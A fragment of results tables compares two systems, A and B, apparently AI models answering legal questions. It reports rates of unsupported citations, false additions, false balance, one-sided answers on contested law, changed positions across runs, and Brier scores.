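| Right conclusion, but a source doesn't support its claim | 22 (9.2%) | 19 (7.9%) | −1.3 (−5.5 to 3.0) |
| False additions at severity 4, 3, 2 and 1 | 5, 7, 11, 16 | 6, 9, 8, 12 | – |
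| False balance (settled law presented as open) | 15 (6.3%) | 6 (2.5%) | −3.8 (−6.9 to −0.6) |

| Contested questions (60) | A | B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers (open law presented as settled) | 21 (35.0%) | 33 (55.0%) | 20.0 (4.8 to 35.2) |
| Gave the main positions and who holds them | 31 (51.7%) | 22 (36.7%) | −15.0 (−29.5 to −0.5) |
| Changed sides between the three runs | 9 (15.0%) | 6 (10.0%) | −5.0 (−15.8 to 5.8) |
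| Average Brier score above the best possible | .05 | .10 | .05 (.01 to .09) |
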